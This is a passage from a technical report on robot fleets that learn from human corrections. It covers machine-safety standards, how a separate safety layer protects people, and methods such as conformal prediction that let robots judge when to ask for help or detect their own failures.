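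Corrections alone seem to have improved performance only up to a point. As more robots joined, the gains levelled off on two tasks and performance declined on a third. The researchers suggest that people may not have been able to monitor and correct so many robots. The quality of the teaching may also have limited the gains. When six people did the same tasks by remote control, they succeeded about 81% of the time, almost exactly the average for policies trained on corrections, though the two rates were less close on individual tasks.

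Other recent work also treats human corrections as imperfect. *ROVE* (2026) assumes that corrections to humanoid robots will vary in quality, and cites research in which poorly matched takeovers made a robot's hand jump and worsened its later performance. *BEE* (2026) reports that people correct some directions of movement consistently and others erratically, so its policy stays close to the human correction only in the consistent directions. The policy averaged 91.2% success on three real tasks and needed fewer interventions than the comparison methods.

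Even the fleet that no longer needed corrections still needed people to judge results and reset workspaces. During one day's training, its 96 robots made 9,834 attempts at packing phones, and they stopped for an hour when the operators went to lunch. A parcel line would need less of this work, because the next parcel arrives by itself and a camera can often check the result. But some attempts would still fail. At three minutes a box, 96 robots would pack 1,920 boxes an hour, and at the final success rate of 98.3% they would get about 32 wrong. The robots in π*0.6 (2025), which made espresso, folded laundry and assembled boxes, also relied on people to judge results, intervene and reset each attempt.

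### Symbotic's remote recovery programme

Symbotic builds automated warehouses in which mobile robots carry cases through a large storage structure. If a robot cannot recover from a problem such as a spill or a misaligned case, workers may have to shut down a small section and go inside. The company's *Teleoperations* describes an alternative in which a remote operator replays the robot's failed attempt and looks through its cameras. The operator also guides the robot along ten axes of motion, which makes this teleoperation rather than remote assistance.

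Symbotic says remote operators can now correct nearly 90% of the situations where a robot needs recovery. Its staff also look for patterns in the interventions so they can program robots to recover by themselves. In this slower version of the learning loop, engineers interpret the corrections before changing the robots.

The 90% figure measures how often a person can avoid entering the structure. It would stay the same even if the robots got stuck just as often every year, as long as operators rescued nine out of ten remotely. To show that human help is temporary, Symbotic would need to publish the number of interventions per thousand cases moved for each of several years.

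### The HMND 01 trial at Siemens

In a two-week trial at a Siemens electronics factory in Erlangen, Germany, a wheeled humanoid robot called HMND 01 Alpha moved containers from a stack to a conveyor, where workers collected them. Humanoid (2026), the British company that makes the robot, reported 60 container moves an hour, more than eight hours of uptime and a success rate above 90%. Siemens (2026) later published the same figures.

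The eight-hour figure is easy to misread because a robot can be in service for a whole shift but work alone for much shorter periods. The trade publication Verdict reported more than eight hours of continuous operation, but Humanoid claimed only "more than 30 minutes" of continuous autonomous work. Siemens' *Humanoids loading crates robot dogs sniffing out gas leaks* gives eight hours as the robot's daily operating time.

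At a success rate just above 90%, the robot could fail up to six moves an hour, or 48 in eight hours, though the actual number may have been much lower. At this pace, the robot makes 30 moves in 30 minutes. If each move had an independent 90% chance of success, it would complete all 30 only about 4% of the time. With a 98% chance per move, it would complete them all about 55% of the time. The robot therefore probably either had a success rate well above 90% or carried on after some failures without help.

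Neither company's press release explains who resolved the failed moves. Humanoid lists "overall" and "autonomous" success rates separately, which suggests that people may have helped with some moves, but it does not define the terms. Humanoid's *Introducing KinetIQ* describes one way this could happen. The robot's software checks whether the policy is making progress and, if not, requests help from a person, remote or on site, who can give new instructions or control the robot directly. Alternatively, a worker at the conveyor may simply have picked up the container.

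The answer makes a large difference to the staff time required. Six remote answers of six seconds each would take 36 seconds of someone's time every hour. Six visits of two minutes each would take 12 minutes, so one person could look after at most five robots. The trial shows that the robot could do useful work at a modest pace, but the companies did not publish how often people intervened at the start and at the end, so it is not evidence that the need for help was falling.

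### What a falling request rate can mean

Robot makers have good commercial reasons to reduce human intervention. *1,000 humanoid robots. 1 factory* (Koetsier, 2026), which includes a conversation with Hexagon Robotics president Arnaud Robert about the company's humanoid robot, lists human intervention and cycle time as the two metrics that matter most to Hexagon. But requests for help can fall for reasons other than the robots becoming more skilled.

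A robot can ask for help less often without having improved. Engineers may have changed the threshold for asking. Hoque and colleagues, for example, used thresholds to control how much help their simulated robots requested. The work may also have become easier. Suppose a robot asks for help with 1% of plain boxes and 10% of soft bags. If bags make up a fifth of the parcels, it asks for help with 2.8% of them all. If a customer then moves most of its bags to another site and bags fall to a twentieth of the parcels, the rate almost halves, to 1.45%, even though the robot hasn't changed.

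To tell these causes apart, engineers can run the old and new versions on the same recorded scenes, with the same threshold, and compare their choices with answers known to be correct. The known answers are necessary because a retrained model may give higher scores to everything, including its mistakes. Someone should also check a random sample of the picks the robot made without asking for help. If the robot is only guessing more often, errors in that sample will usually rise.

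Recorded scenes work well for testing a parcel arm that chooses each pick from a single image, but less well for a policy that makes hundreds of small movements, because each movement affects what its cameras show next. Engineers can't tell from a recording of the old policy what situations the new one will get into, the same problem that led to DAgger. They therefore need physical trials on a fixed set of tasks, like the 120 trials per task in *Learning from Fleet Experience*.

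The learning loop also keeps changing the robot that people supervise. In *SOP*, a new version of the policy typically reaches the robots within seconds or tens of seconds, and they switch to it between attempts. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, robots doing the same task could be running different versions, and training on experience from only eight robots lowered success at stool assembly and phone packing below its starting level.

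## The case for safety that does not rely on the supervisor

When a fleet can receive a new policy within seconds, people near a robot cannot predict from experience exactly how it will move. Machine-safety engineers think those people should be safe without having to predict it, even if the robot's policy is poor, its remote supervisor clicks on the wrong parcel and nobody has read the warning sign.

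The main argument against relying on the supervisor for safety is that people are too slow and make too many mistakes. ISO 13855, the international standard for how far safeguards must be from a hazard, assumes that a person can move at up to 2 metres a second. At that speed, a hand one metre from an arm reaches it in half a second, whereas Plus One's crew chiefs take five to six seconds to answer a request. A supervisor beside the cell could react faster, but might be looking at another machine.

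### The order of risk reduction

ISO 12100, the international standard on general principles of safe machine design, sets out the order in which designers should reduce risk. They first identify the hazards and estimate how badly each could injure someone and how likely that is. They then remove or reduce hazards through inherently safe design, and add protective measures such as fences and automatic stops where hazards remain. They rely on information for use, such as warnings, manuals and training, only for the risk left over. The robot standard ISO 10218-1 has requirements for all three types of measure, according to ANSI.

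For a parcel arm, an engineer might start by choosing a lighter arm and putting the reject bin outside the cell, so that nobody has to go in to empty it. The engineer would then add a fence and a gate switch that stops the arm, and finally a sign warning of unexpected movement.

The order reflects how much has to go right each time. A bin outside the fence protects workers without anyone doing anything. A gate switch protects them as long as it works and nobody has bypassed it. A sign protects only people who notice it, understand it and act on it, perhaps at the end of a night shift. A remote supervisor who is supposed to stop the arm whenever someone appears on camera has the same weakness as the sign, because a person has to notice and act every time.

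Engineers can't design out every hazard, because an arm that moves 1,500 parcels an hour has to be fairly fast and strong. Much of the protection therefore comes from safety functions, and engineers need a way to decide how reliable each one must be.

### What a required reliability means

Engineers rate a safety function by its average probability of dangerous failure per hour. A failure is dangerous if it removes the protection, for example when a gate switch sticks and the controller registers an open gate as closed. The probability doesn't include failures that only stop the arm needlessly.

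ISO 13849-1, a standard on safety-related control systems, divides these probabilities into five performance levels, from PL a to PL e. PL d, the usual target where people and robots share a space, covers probabilities from one in ten million per hour up to, but not including, one in a million. At the upper limit, an arm running day and night would average one dangerous failure in 114 years, and a warehouse with 60 such arms would average one about every two years. Injuries should be much rarer, because a failure can injure someone only if a person is in the way before the fault is discovered.

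Suppose instead that a supervisor had to stop the arm whenever the gate opened. If the gate opened twice an hour and the supervisor missed one opening in a thousand, protection would fail 0.002 times an hour, or 2,000 times the upper limit for PL d. The comparison is inexact, because a broken switch stays broken until someone finds it, while an inattentive person may be alert again a minute later. But the gap is so large that better training is unlikely to close it.

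Besides a low failure rate, ISO 13849-1 sets requirements for the control system's architecture and how it detects faults. In a Category 3 architecture, for instance, a single fault must not remove the protection, so designers usually provide two independent channels. They must also guard against causes that could disable both channels at once, such as a software error common to both.

### The 2025 revision of ISO 10218

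ISO published a new edition of its industrial robot standard in February 2025, after nearly eight years of work, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). Nelson Shea, who led the working group and works for the robot maker Universal Robots, writes in *Warning! Explicit Content* (2025) that the new edition mainly makes explicit what careful readers of the 2011 edition had to infer.

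The standard has separate parts for the robot and its application. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* treats the robot as an incomplete machine, because an arm alone has no gripper, parcels or task. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* covers the robot application, which includes the gripper, workpieces, task program and supporting machinery. It also covers the robot cell, which adds the safeguards. The division matters because the danger depends on the job. In ISO's example, a small hot bolt can do more harm than a large box of paper tissues. By this definition, a new picking program or a new kind of parcel changes the application even if the arm stays the same.

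The standard does not use the phrase "collaborative robot" because only an application can be "collaborative", meaning that people and the robot work within the same safeguarded space. Nelson Shea explains that a cell does not need a fence, since scanners, light curtains or the arm's own safety functions may protect people instead. A warehouse that buys the components and assembles its own cell has to meet the requirements of Part 2 itself.

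Part 1 also introduces two classes of robot. *New standards for industrial robots* (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025) analyses them, partly from the standard's final draft. A Class I robot has moving parts of at most 10 kg, a top speed of at most 250 millimetres a second and a maximum force of at most 50 newtons. It must be physically unable to exceed these limits, even without a safety function. Every other robot is Class II. At 250 millimetres a second, an arm that makes a pick every 2.4 seconds could travel only 60 cm per pick, so a fast parcel arm is almost certainly Class II.

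Class I safety functions need only reach PL b, which allows a maximum rate of dangerous failures ten times that of PL d. This is reasonable for a robot too weak to hurt anyone, but even a weak robot can be dangerous when it holds a blade. Ferraro and colleagues at Inail, Italy's workplace insurance institute, point out that an integrator may then need more reliable safety functions than the robot provides. If a stop function depends on a PL b robot and a PL c gripper in series, and the integrator knows only those levels, the integrator can claim no more than PL b for the whole function.

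According to Nelson Shea, Part 1 requires more than 20 safety functions, compared with only a few in 2011. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* lists some of the default levels in Part 2. The protective stop, which doesn't depend on a person acting, has a default of PL d, a higher level of reliability than the PL c set for the emergency stop, which somebody has to press. Designers may depart from the defaults if they carry out a more thorough risk assessment. In September 2026 the European Union accepted both parts as harmonised standards under the directive that its new Machinery Regulation will replace.

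The requirements on operating modes cover people who have to be near a moving arm. In automatic mode, the arm runs its task with the cell's safeguards in place. In manual mode, a worker may move the arm from inside the cell, and the reduced-speed function limits it to 250 millimetres a second. The arm moves only while the worker holds a three-position switch halfway down. It stops if the worker lets go or squeezes hard in alarm.

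Part 1 also lists single-point-of-control among the safety functions. It is meant to prevent anyone from starting the arm from elsewhere while a worker in the cell has control of it. In supervised autonomy, that must include the crew chief, whose click should have no effect until the worker has left the cell and returned the arm to automatic mode.

### Separating the task from the safety functions

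A parcel arm can have two layers of control. The task layer takes the pictures, scores the parcels, asks for help and plans the arm's path. The safety layer monitors the arm's actual speed, position and force, along with the gate switch and any scanners, and stops the arm if it reaches a limit. Neither the policy nor the remote supervisor can change those limits.

If the crew chief clicks on the clear bag lying over the box, but the software misjudges the bag's position and plans a path towards the fence, the safety layer stops the arm at the boundary of its permitted space. If a newly released policy commands the arm to move too fast, the speed limit still applies. If a worker opens the gate, the arm cannot restart until the gate is closed and someone deliberately resets the stop. The safety layer can do all this without information about whether the bag and the box are one parcel.

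The limits must allow for the time needed to detect a person and stop the arm. If that takes half a second, someone moving at 2 metres a second covers one metre in the meantime. The scanner must therefore detect people at least one metre away, plus the distance the arm travels in that time and a margin for measurement error. If a heavier gripper lengthens the time to 0.7 seconds, the person covers 1.4 metres, and the old detection distance is no longer safe.

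Some research systems check each movement before the arm makes it. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (Thumm, Frei and colleagues, 2026) uses a program called SARA shield, which adds a complete stop to the end of every small movement that the task layer proposes. The arm makes the movement only if it could then stop without entering any space a person might have reached by then. Otherwise it follows the last stopping plan that passed the check. Since the arm starts at rest and always has an approved way to stop, the safety argument holds for any series of commands, whether from a learned policy or a remote person. The argument requires a correct estimate of where people might be.

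### Robots that may fall when they stop

Protective stops work on the assumption that a stationary robot is safer than a moving one, which is usually true of an arm bolted to the floor. But a two-legged robot has to keep correcting its balance, so cutting the power may make it fall on the person in danger. A 70 kg robot whose centre of mass drops by 70 cm releases about 480 joules, the same as its kinetic energy when moving at 3.7 metres a second.

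Engineers can keep the power on while the robot stands still, or make it crouch before switching it off. Either way, people's safety depends on the software that controls its balance, which may be a learned policy. Engineers could also keep people far enough away that the robot can't fall on them, though that would rule out much of the work a company might want a humanoid to do.

No existing ISO standard covers this problem in factories. According to the proposal for a new one, ISO 10218 leaves out the risks of mobility, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, and the standard for service robots doesn't cover industrial sites. The new standard, ISO 25785-1, will fill this gap. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power.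 The number of legs doesn't matter, and some wheeled robots qualify. The HMND 01 at Siemens would meet this definition only if it needed power to stay upright.

By June 2026 the draft had reached committee consultation, an early stage at which experts can still change it substantially. ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* gives a target publication date of May 2028 and says more than 120 experts from 17 countries are involved. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026), by Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the work, says the aim is to define safe outcomes and let manufacturers choose how to achieve them. A second part, on applications, will come later. Sárosi's *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety, while fewer addressed standards.

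### Learned systems that detect people

Keeping safety separate from the task is also harder when the safety layer uses a neural network to detect people. The network may fail in conditions unlike its training data, much as a parcel arm's vision system can be overconfident about clear film. But it could let an arm keep working near a person when a simple safety zone would stop it.

Thumm and colleagues tried to put a statistical limit on the errors. Their software uses two camera views to estimate the positions of 13 joints on a person's body. It predicts the next 0.4 seconds of movement from the past two seconds and surrounds each predicted joint with a sphere. They sized the spheres using conformal prediction, which checks a model against recordings kept out of its training. They compared the model's errors on those recordings with the uncertainty it had estimated, then scaled the spheres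 so that each should contain the joint's true position 99.99% of the time.

The model based on ISO 13855 assumes instead that a person may move at 2 metres a second in any direction, so the space the arm must avoid grows quickly. The learned spheres had a median volume 7.6 times smaller. The researchers then tested whether the system could meet the upper limit for PL d, using this calculation:

dangerous failures per hour = checks per hour × chance of a prediction error × chance that an error leads to dangerous contact

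SARA shield made 900,000 checks an hour in the test, and the chance of a prediction error was about 1.3%. To estimate how often an error would lead to dangerous contact, the researchers simulated the faulty predictions with the person at random positions around the robot. They found four dangerous contacts in 265 billion placements. From these figures, they calculated with 99.999% confidence that there would be at most 0.95 dangerous contacts per million hours.

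This is only just below the limit of one per million, and it assumes that a person is in the robot's path for 2.3 minutes an hour. If the risk rises in proportion to that time, 2.5 minutes would be too long. In the same test, the ISO 13855 model had an upper bound of about 0.16 per million hours, so the smaller spheres reduced the safety margin. The test was also somewhat easier for both methods because the researchers removed recordings in which a body part moved faster than 2 metres a second.

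When the researchers used the model's own uncertainty estimates without the conformal correction, the upper bound rose to 0.016 dangerous failures an hour, or about one every 62 hours. A model can therefore predict movement fairly well and still underestimate its uncertainty by far too much for a safety function.

The test recordings came from one person, and the method assumes that only one person is present. The system also has a single channel, so it can't meet Category 3 by itself. Thumm and colleagues therefore describe their failure rate as necessary but not sufficient for PL d. In every test on a real arm, the robot stopped before the operator could reach it, but they don't report the number of tests.

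Companies are already selling arms that detect people instead of relying on a fence. Mantis Robotics (2026) claims PL d certification for all the safety features of its MR-1, which has built-in object detection and a top speed of 10 metres a second. The announcement doesn't specify whether the detection is learned, so it is weak evidence that anyone has certified a neural network for this purpose.

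### What the safety layer leaves open

An arm can stay within every safety limit and still do bad work. A force of 50 newtons, about the weight of 5 kg, can crush a box of eggs. A safety layer will also allow an arm to send parcels to the wrong city all night. The task layer and the crew chief must still prevent such mistakes.

The safety layer also can't sense some dangers to people. A system that monitors speed and position won't detect that a parcel is leaking acid or that a damaged battery has begun to smoke. ISO's Part 2 does not cover the handling of loads such as acids and molten metals, so a company that handles them has to find its protective measures elsewhere. Workers may also enter a cell for maintenance with some safeguards suspended, and some have died doing such work. A supervisor who notices smoke or a person lying behind the belt should be able to stop the arm. Safety engineers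 don't object to this extra protection, provided that nobody uses it to justify leaving out a sensor or a guard.

Robot makers complain instead that worst-case assumptions make robots stop when nobody is in danger. The smaller volumes in Thumm's study suggest how much working space those assumptions take up. Frequent needless stops can also tempt workers to bypass the device that causes them. An engineer can often prevent these stops by moving a walkway or a loading point, but a cramped warehouse may not have room.

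Critics can also point out that fourteen years passed between editions of ISO 10218, while some fleets update their policies within seconds. Keeping safety functions separate from the policy handles this well for the parcel arm, because its speed limit and gate switch stay the same whatever policy it runs. It works less well for a walking robot with a learned balance controller, or for an arm that uses a learned model to locate people. Updating that software changes the safety function itself, so engineers have to test it again before anyone goes near the robot.

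Even on the parcel arm, safety depends on the people who set the limits and maintain the sensors. They have hours to do it, and colleagues can check their work, which is a large advantage over a crew chief with six seconds. But if one of them enters the wrong weight for a gripper, the stopping distance may be wrong on every shift until somebody finds the mistake.

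## Whether a robot can tell when it needs help

A remote supervisor can correct only the cases that the robot passes on, so the quality of the work depends on whether the robot can tell when it is unsure. If a sorting arm asks for help too rarely, it sends parcels to the wrong city, and if it asks too often, it uses up the human time that its owner hoped to save. A gate switch doesn't depend on this judgment, because it stops the arm however sure the software is about a parcel.

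### Unclear instructions, unfamiliar scenes and missing skills

Sometimes the instruction is unclear. Suppose a worker tells a robot arm to set aside "the damaged box", and two boxes have dents. The image is sharp and the arm could lift either box, so more sensor data won't help. The robot needs to ask which box the worker meant, and a one-word answer may be enough.

Sometimes the scene is unfamiliar. If a manufacturer switches to metallic film, the vision model may outline reflections as separate parcels. A person then has to identify the real parcel in the image, and engineers may want the image for training. But the arm may also lift the shiny parcel without trouble. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) point out in *VLA-FAIL* that an unfamiliar scene doesn't necessarily lead to failure, and that a policy can fail in a scene that looks normal.

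A task can also be beyond the robot's skill. If a parcel's surface is too porous for suction cups to grip, a supervisor can't get it off the belt by clicking on a screen. Somebody has to move it by hand, take over the controls, or teach the policy a different way to pick it up.

If the software misidentifies the problem, it asks for the wrong kind of help. For example, if it reports a porous parcel as a recognition problem, the crew chief will click on the parcel, the arm will fail again, and the same request may come back.

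### Why a raw confidence score is a poor trigger

The simplest rule is for the robot to ask for help whenever its best option scores below a fixed number. But the score often isn't a reliable estimate of the chance of success. Many neural networks convert their internal outputs into scores that add up to one. Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025) note in *INSIGHT* that this conversion discards information about how much evidence the network had. Two options can each score 50% because the evidence for both is strong or because there is hardly any for either.

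The shares add up to one even when every option is bad, so a bad option can still get a high score. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) gives the example of a robot that has to put a block in the hole on the user's dominant-hand side. If every movement the policy proposes leads to the right-hand hole, a vision-language model strongly favours that hole, even though the user may be left-handed.

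The score a language model gives a plan can depend on things unrelated to the task. The model calculates a plan's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its pieces of text, so longer plans tend to score lower. Researchers can avoid this by turning the plans into a multiple-choice question, but then the option labels may affect the scores. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) reports that GPT-3.5 favoured options labelled D and E over those labelled A and B.

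Asking a model how confident it is may not help much either. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) tested software agents, which use a language model to carry out tasks in many steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the number of steps taken so far. A robot that plans with a language model could have the same weakness, though the study did not test robots.

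Lin and colleagues also show that accurate confidence scores for single steps don't guarantee an accurate score for the whole task. Suppose a policy makes 50 decisions per job, each with a 99% chance of being right, and one mistake ruins the job. With the same step scores, the policy completes about 61% of its jobs if the mistakes are independent, but 99% if they all fall in the same few jobs.

### Conformal prediction and KnowNo

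Conformal prediction, which Thumm and colleagues used to size the spheres around a person's joints, can also turn unreliable scores into a rule for when a robot should ask for help. Ren and colleagues, at Princeton University and Google DeepMind, applied it this way in KnowNo, a system for robots that plan with a language model. KnowNo is now mainly of historical interest, but it is a clear example of the idea, and researchers still compare their methods with it.

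KnowNo first has the language model write four possible next steps, labelled A to D. The software adds option E, "an option not listed here", and the model assigns each option a probability. Engineers have already run the same procedure on calibration cases for which they know the right answer. For each case, they calculate an error score, which is one minus the probability the model assigned to the right answer. If the model assigned the right answer a probability of 0.60, the error score is 0.40.

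They then sort the error scores from smallest to largest and choose a cut-off. For *N* calibration cases and a permitted failure rate of ε, the cut-off is the *k*th smallest score, where:

*k* = (*N* + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up

With 19 cases and a 90% target, *k* is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the cut-off is the 18th smallest score. Suppose that score is 0.75. In a new case, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.25. If the options have probabilities of 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, only one remains and the robot acts. If the probabilities are 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15, two remain and the robot asks a person to choose between them. If there are five options with a probability of 0.20 each, none remains and the robot also asks for help.

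If the new case comes from the same source as the 19 old ones, its error score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. With the 18th old score as the cut-off, the new score therefore has an 18 in 20 chance of being no larger than the cut-off, which keeps the right option in the set. This holds even if the model's probabilities are badly wrong, but bad probabilities lead to larger sets and more questions. In tests without a physical robot, KnowNo reached its target with both GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, but it asked for help in 86% of cases with GPT-3.5 and 67% with PaLM 2.

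A real warehouse would need more than 19 calibration cases. The 90% is an average over all the calibration sets that the engineers might have collected, and they have only one. About one in twelve sets of 19 cases would, by chance, give a cut-off that keeps the right option less than 80% of the time. Ren and colleagues used 400 cases and a stricter cut-off to be 99% sure that their calibration set met the target.

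In one experiment, an arm using KnowNo sorted toy food by a simulated person's preferences, and the researchers told the language model only some of them. The arm completed 74% of its 50 trials, against a target of 75%, while a version that never asked for help completed 38%. KnowNo asked for help at 58% of steps. A simpler rule, which keeps adding options until their raw scores reach a chosen total, had to ask at 72% of steps to plan equally well. But KnowNo still asked at least once in 92% of trials, and a robot that asks that often is hardly doing routine work alone. The researchers had made the tasks ambiguous on purpose, so a factory with clearer instructions should see fewer requests.

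### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee is only that the right option will be in the set. To complete the task, the robot must also be able to carry out the chosen step, and the person must answer correctly. In KnowNo's kitchen experiment, a mobile robot with an 85% target had the right plan in 87% of trials but completed the task in only 76%. The guarantee did not cover failures of the arm, such as a slipped grasp.

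It is also an average over similar cases, so it can hide poor performance on one type of parcel. Suppose a tenth of parcels come in clear film. If the right option is in the set for 95% of the other parcels but only 45% of the film ones, the overall figure is still 90%. A separate cut-off for film would fix this if engineers had enough film calibration cases. In *Particle-Based Conformal Prediction for Contact-Aware Uncertainty Calibration in Stratified Configuration Spaces*, Marques, Popov and Berenson (2026) did something comparable for robot movement. They allowed for different amounts of uncertainty when a robot was touching an obstacle and when it was moving freely, and they met the target in both conditions in simulation.

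The most serious limitation for a warehouse is that new cases must resemble the calibration cases. Suppose a supplier changes its packaging, and the right option's error score now exceeds 0.75 in 30% of cases instead of 10%. The cut-off stays at 0.75 and the software still reports a 90% target, but the right option is missing from 30% of the sets. If a single wrong option remains in the set, the robot acts on it without asking. Glare from a new lamp can have the same effect.

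A new policy, even a better one, also breaks the guarantee, because the cut-off came from the old policy's scores. If retraining raises the scores of right and wrong options alike, more wrong options will pass the cut-off. Yuan and colleagues therefore recalibrate their system after each round of training. But Ren and colleagues took an hour and a half to label 400 single-step cases for calibration, while AgiBot's robots can receive a new policy within seconds. If engineers updated policies that quickly, they would have to accept periods without a valid guarantee; to avoid those, they would have to release policies less often. Each recalibration may also change how often the robot asks for help, so supervisors should know when it happens.

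### Reading doubt from a robot model's outputs

KnowNo chooses among a few plans written in words. A vision-language-action model produces movements directly, so it has no short list of plans to score. Karli and colleagues at Yale University looked for signs of uncertainty in the outputs of one such model, π0-FAST. Like a language model, π0-FAST generates a series of tokens (small units of output), choosing each from a probability distribution, and the tokens together encode a short stretch of movement.

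For each token, the researchers recorded how spread out the probabilities were and how unlikely the chosen token was. They added two estimates meant to separate uncertainty inherent in the situation from uncertainty due to gaps in training. They then used a small neural network to determine from the whole series whether the robot should ask for help or make the movement.

The team tested this with a robot arm in a toy kitchen, on tasks such as lifting a carrot and putting a pot in the sink. They collected 160 runs in familiar scenes and another 469 in which they had moved, turned or replaced objects. They labelled every step, marking the robot as needing help if its next movement would not advance the task. One version of the detector learned from these labels, and another learned only from whether each run had succeeded, which takes much less work to record. For comparison, the researchers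 used conformal prediction to set a cut-off on a single measure of uncertainty, aiming to miss no more than 20% of the steps where the robot needed help.

| Detector | Needed requests made, familiar scenes | Requests that were needed, familiar scenes | Needed requests made, changed scenes | Requests that were needed, changed scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on labelled steps | 78% | 80% | 43% | 73% |
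| Trained on the outcome of each run | 19% | 85% | 10% | 71% |
| Conformal cut-off | 82% | 32% | 75% | 45% |

The detector trained on labelled steps worked fairly well in familiar scenes, but when the scenes changed, it missed more than half of the steps that needed help. This is discouraging, because a help detector matters most when the robot meets something new, such as new packaging.

In familiar scenes, the conformal cut-off missed 18% of the steps that needed help, which was within its guaranteed limit. The guarantee did not cover false alarms, and two-thirds of the method's requests for help were unnecessary. In changed scenes, where the guarantee no longer applied, the method missed 25% of the steps that needed help. Part of the problem may be that it reduced the whole series of tokens to one number, which loses any pattern in how uncertainty changed from token to token.

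When the researchers trained the detector on familiar and changed scenes together, it caught 70% of the steps that needed help in a similar mixture. Training on varied scenes may recover much of the loss, at least for the kinds of change that engineers think to include. In failed runs, the detector trained on labels for each step first asked for help at about step 5.6 on average, compared with step 7.9 for the detector trained on outcomes. It also interrupted successful runs more often, with 0.71 requests per run compared with 0.12.

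Karli and colleagues acknowledge that their step labels were subjective, since people can disagree about whether a movement advances the task. The experiment also used only one robot model on the real arm.

### Choosing to act, ask or learn

The detectors in the toy kitchen decide whether to ask for help, but they don't identify what kind of help the robot needs. Yuan and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, built a system that tries to distinguish an unclear instruction from a missing skill. The policy first proposes ten movements. A world model, which is a neural network, predicts what the cameras would show after each one. A vision-language model describes these predicted outcomes in words, and another selects the descriptions that match the instruction or chooses "none of the above".

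Conformal prediction then produces a set of options, much as in KnowNo. If the set contains one movement, the robot carries it out. If it contains several options, the robot asks a question, such as which bin the user means. If it contains only "none of the above", the robot asks a person to take over the controls. The researchers use the recording of the person's corrections to train a small additional policy that corrects the original one.

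To deal with overconfidence, the researchers prompt the vision-language model to list what the user might mean before it judges the movements. For the block and the dominant hand, the list has to include both a left-handed and a right-handed user. If all ten movements use the right-hand hole, "none of the above" now gets a reasonable share of the probability.

Each task had 80 calibration cases and 40 test cases, with an 85% target. In one task, a robot arm put a cup into a bin for clean or dirty items. With 20 ambiguous instructions, an earlier system without calibration chose failing movements in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for the calibrated system. The calibrated system completed 65% of these trials and correctly asked for more help in the remaining 25%.

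After training on human corrections, the robot completed 80% of the ambiguous trials. But its share of wrong movements rose from 10% to 20%, because it no longer asked for further help in any trial. With 20 trials, the increase is from two errors to four, which could easily be chance. It is still a good reason to count errors and requests separately after every update, since a higher success rate can hide an increase in errors made without a warning.

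The system also needed less human effort than two ways of collecting corrections. The researchers divided the number of steps with human intervention by the length of each run, and counted a spoken or written question as one step. In the cup task, the rate was 0.06, compared with 0.10 when a person watched and decided when to step in, and 0.16 when the robot asked because several copies of its policy disagreed. In a harder task, inserting a table leg into a hole, the rates were 0.05, 0.06 and 0.26. The robot that relied on disagreement may have asked so often because there are several good ways to do the task, as with *Fleet-DAgger*'s block pushing.

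The researchers assumed that the imagined outcomes were accurate and that the descriptions were correct and complete, which a crew chief could not take for granted. If the world model wrongly predicts that suction cups will hold a porous parcel, the system will confidently choose a movement that fails. With only 40 test cases, a measured rate of 85% could be off by about 11 percentage points in either direction.

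### Detecting a failure during execution

A robot can be justifiably confident when it starts a task and then run into trouble, for instance when a box slips halfway to the conveyor. Runtime failure detectors check for such problems while the robot is moving. Seligmann and colleagues combine two signals. The first is how far the policy's internal values are from those it produced on its training data. The second is disagreement between successive plans. Many policies plan a short series of movements, carry out the first few and then plan again. The new plan should roughly match the unused part of the old one, so if successive plans keep disagreeing, the policy is probably failing.

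This added one to three milliseconds to each planning step, so it is fast enough to run all the time. The team tested it on six real tasks with two policies, using about 80 runs for each. They scored the detector on a scale where 1 means it could catch every failure without a false alarm. With the policy X-VLA, it scored 1.00 on a kitchen task and 0.93 on a task with cups, but with the policy π0.5 it scored 0.63 on the same cup task. A factory therefore can't assume that a detector that works with one policy will work with another.

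*RAFAIL* (2026) focuses on the relationships that matter to the task, such as the one between a gripper and the object it should be holding. A vision-language model identifies the relationships that matter at each stage from successful demonstrations in advance, so the robot doesn't need to use the model while working. On three real tasks, the detector reached a balanced accuracy of 73.4%, compared with 65.2% for the best alternative. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures a detector catches and the share of normal operation it correctly leaves unflagged. Random guessing would score 50%.

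Engineers usually have far more recordings of success than of failure, so many of these methods set the alarm threshold from successful runs. *FailureSpot* (2026) uses successful runs on known tasks to set a threshold that changes over the course of a movement, then tests it on unseen tasks. The changing threshold allows for stages that normally look uncertain, such as the moment of contact. Like all conformal methods, however, it is weaker on unseen tasks, which may produce different scores even when nothing is wrong.

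In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) measured how much such differences can degrade failure detection. They tested an existing detector on a real robot arm with new objects, clutter, different lighting and changed starting positions. They also built a version trained and calibrated on deliberately altered scenes and reworded instructions. They reported F1, a score between 0 and 1 that is high only if a detector catches most failures and most of its alarms are justified.

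With the policy π0, the existing detector had an F1 score of 0.41 and the new one 0.54, while a detector that always predicted failure would have scored 0.73. With π0-FAST, the existing detector scored 0.75, the new one 0.81, and constant prediction of failure 0.77. The π0 comparison is a little harsh on the two detectors, because more than half the runs failed and F1 does not count successful runs in which a detector correctly stays silent. The researchers also averaged the scores over nine alarm thresholds, some of which an engineer would never choose. Still, a detector that does worse than constant prediction of failure is not ready to be used for deciding when a supervisor looks at a robot. Rajaprakash and colleagues state that their method improves calibration in practice but does not restore the formal guarantee when conditions change.

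### Confident errors

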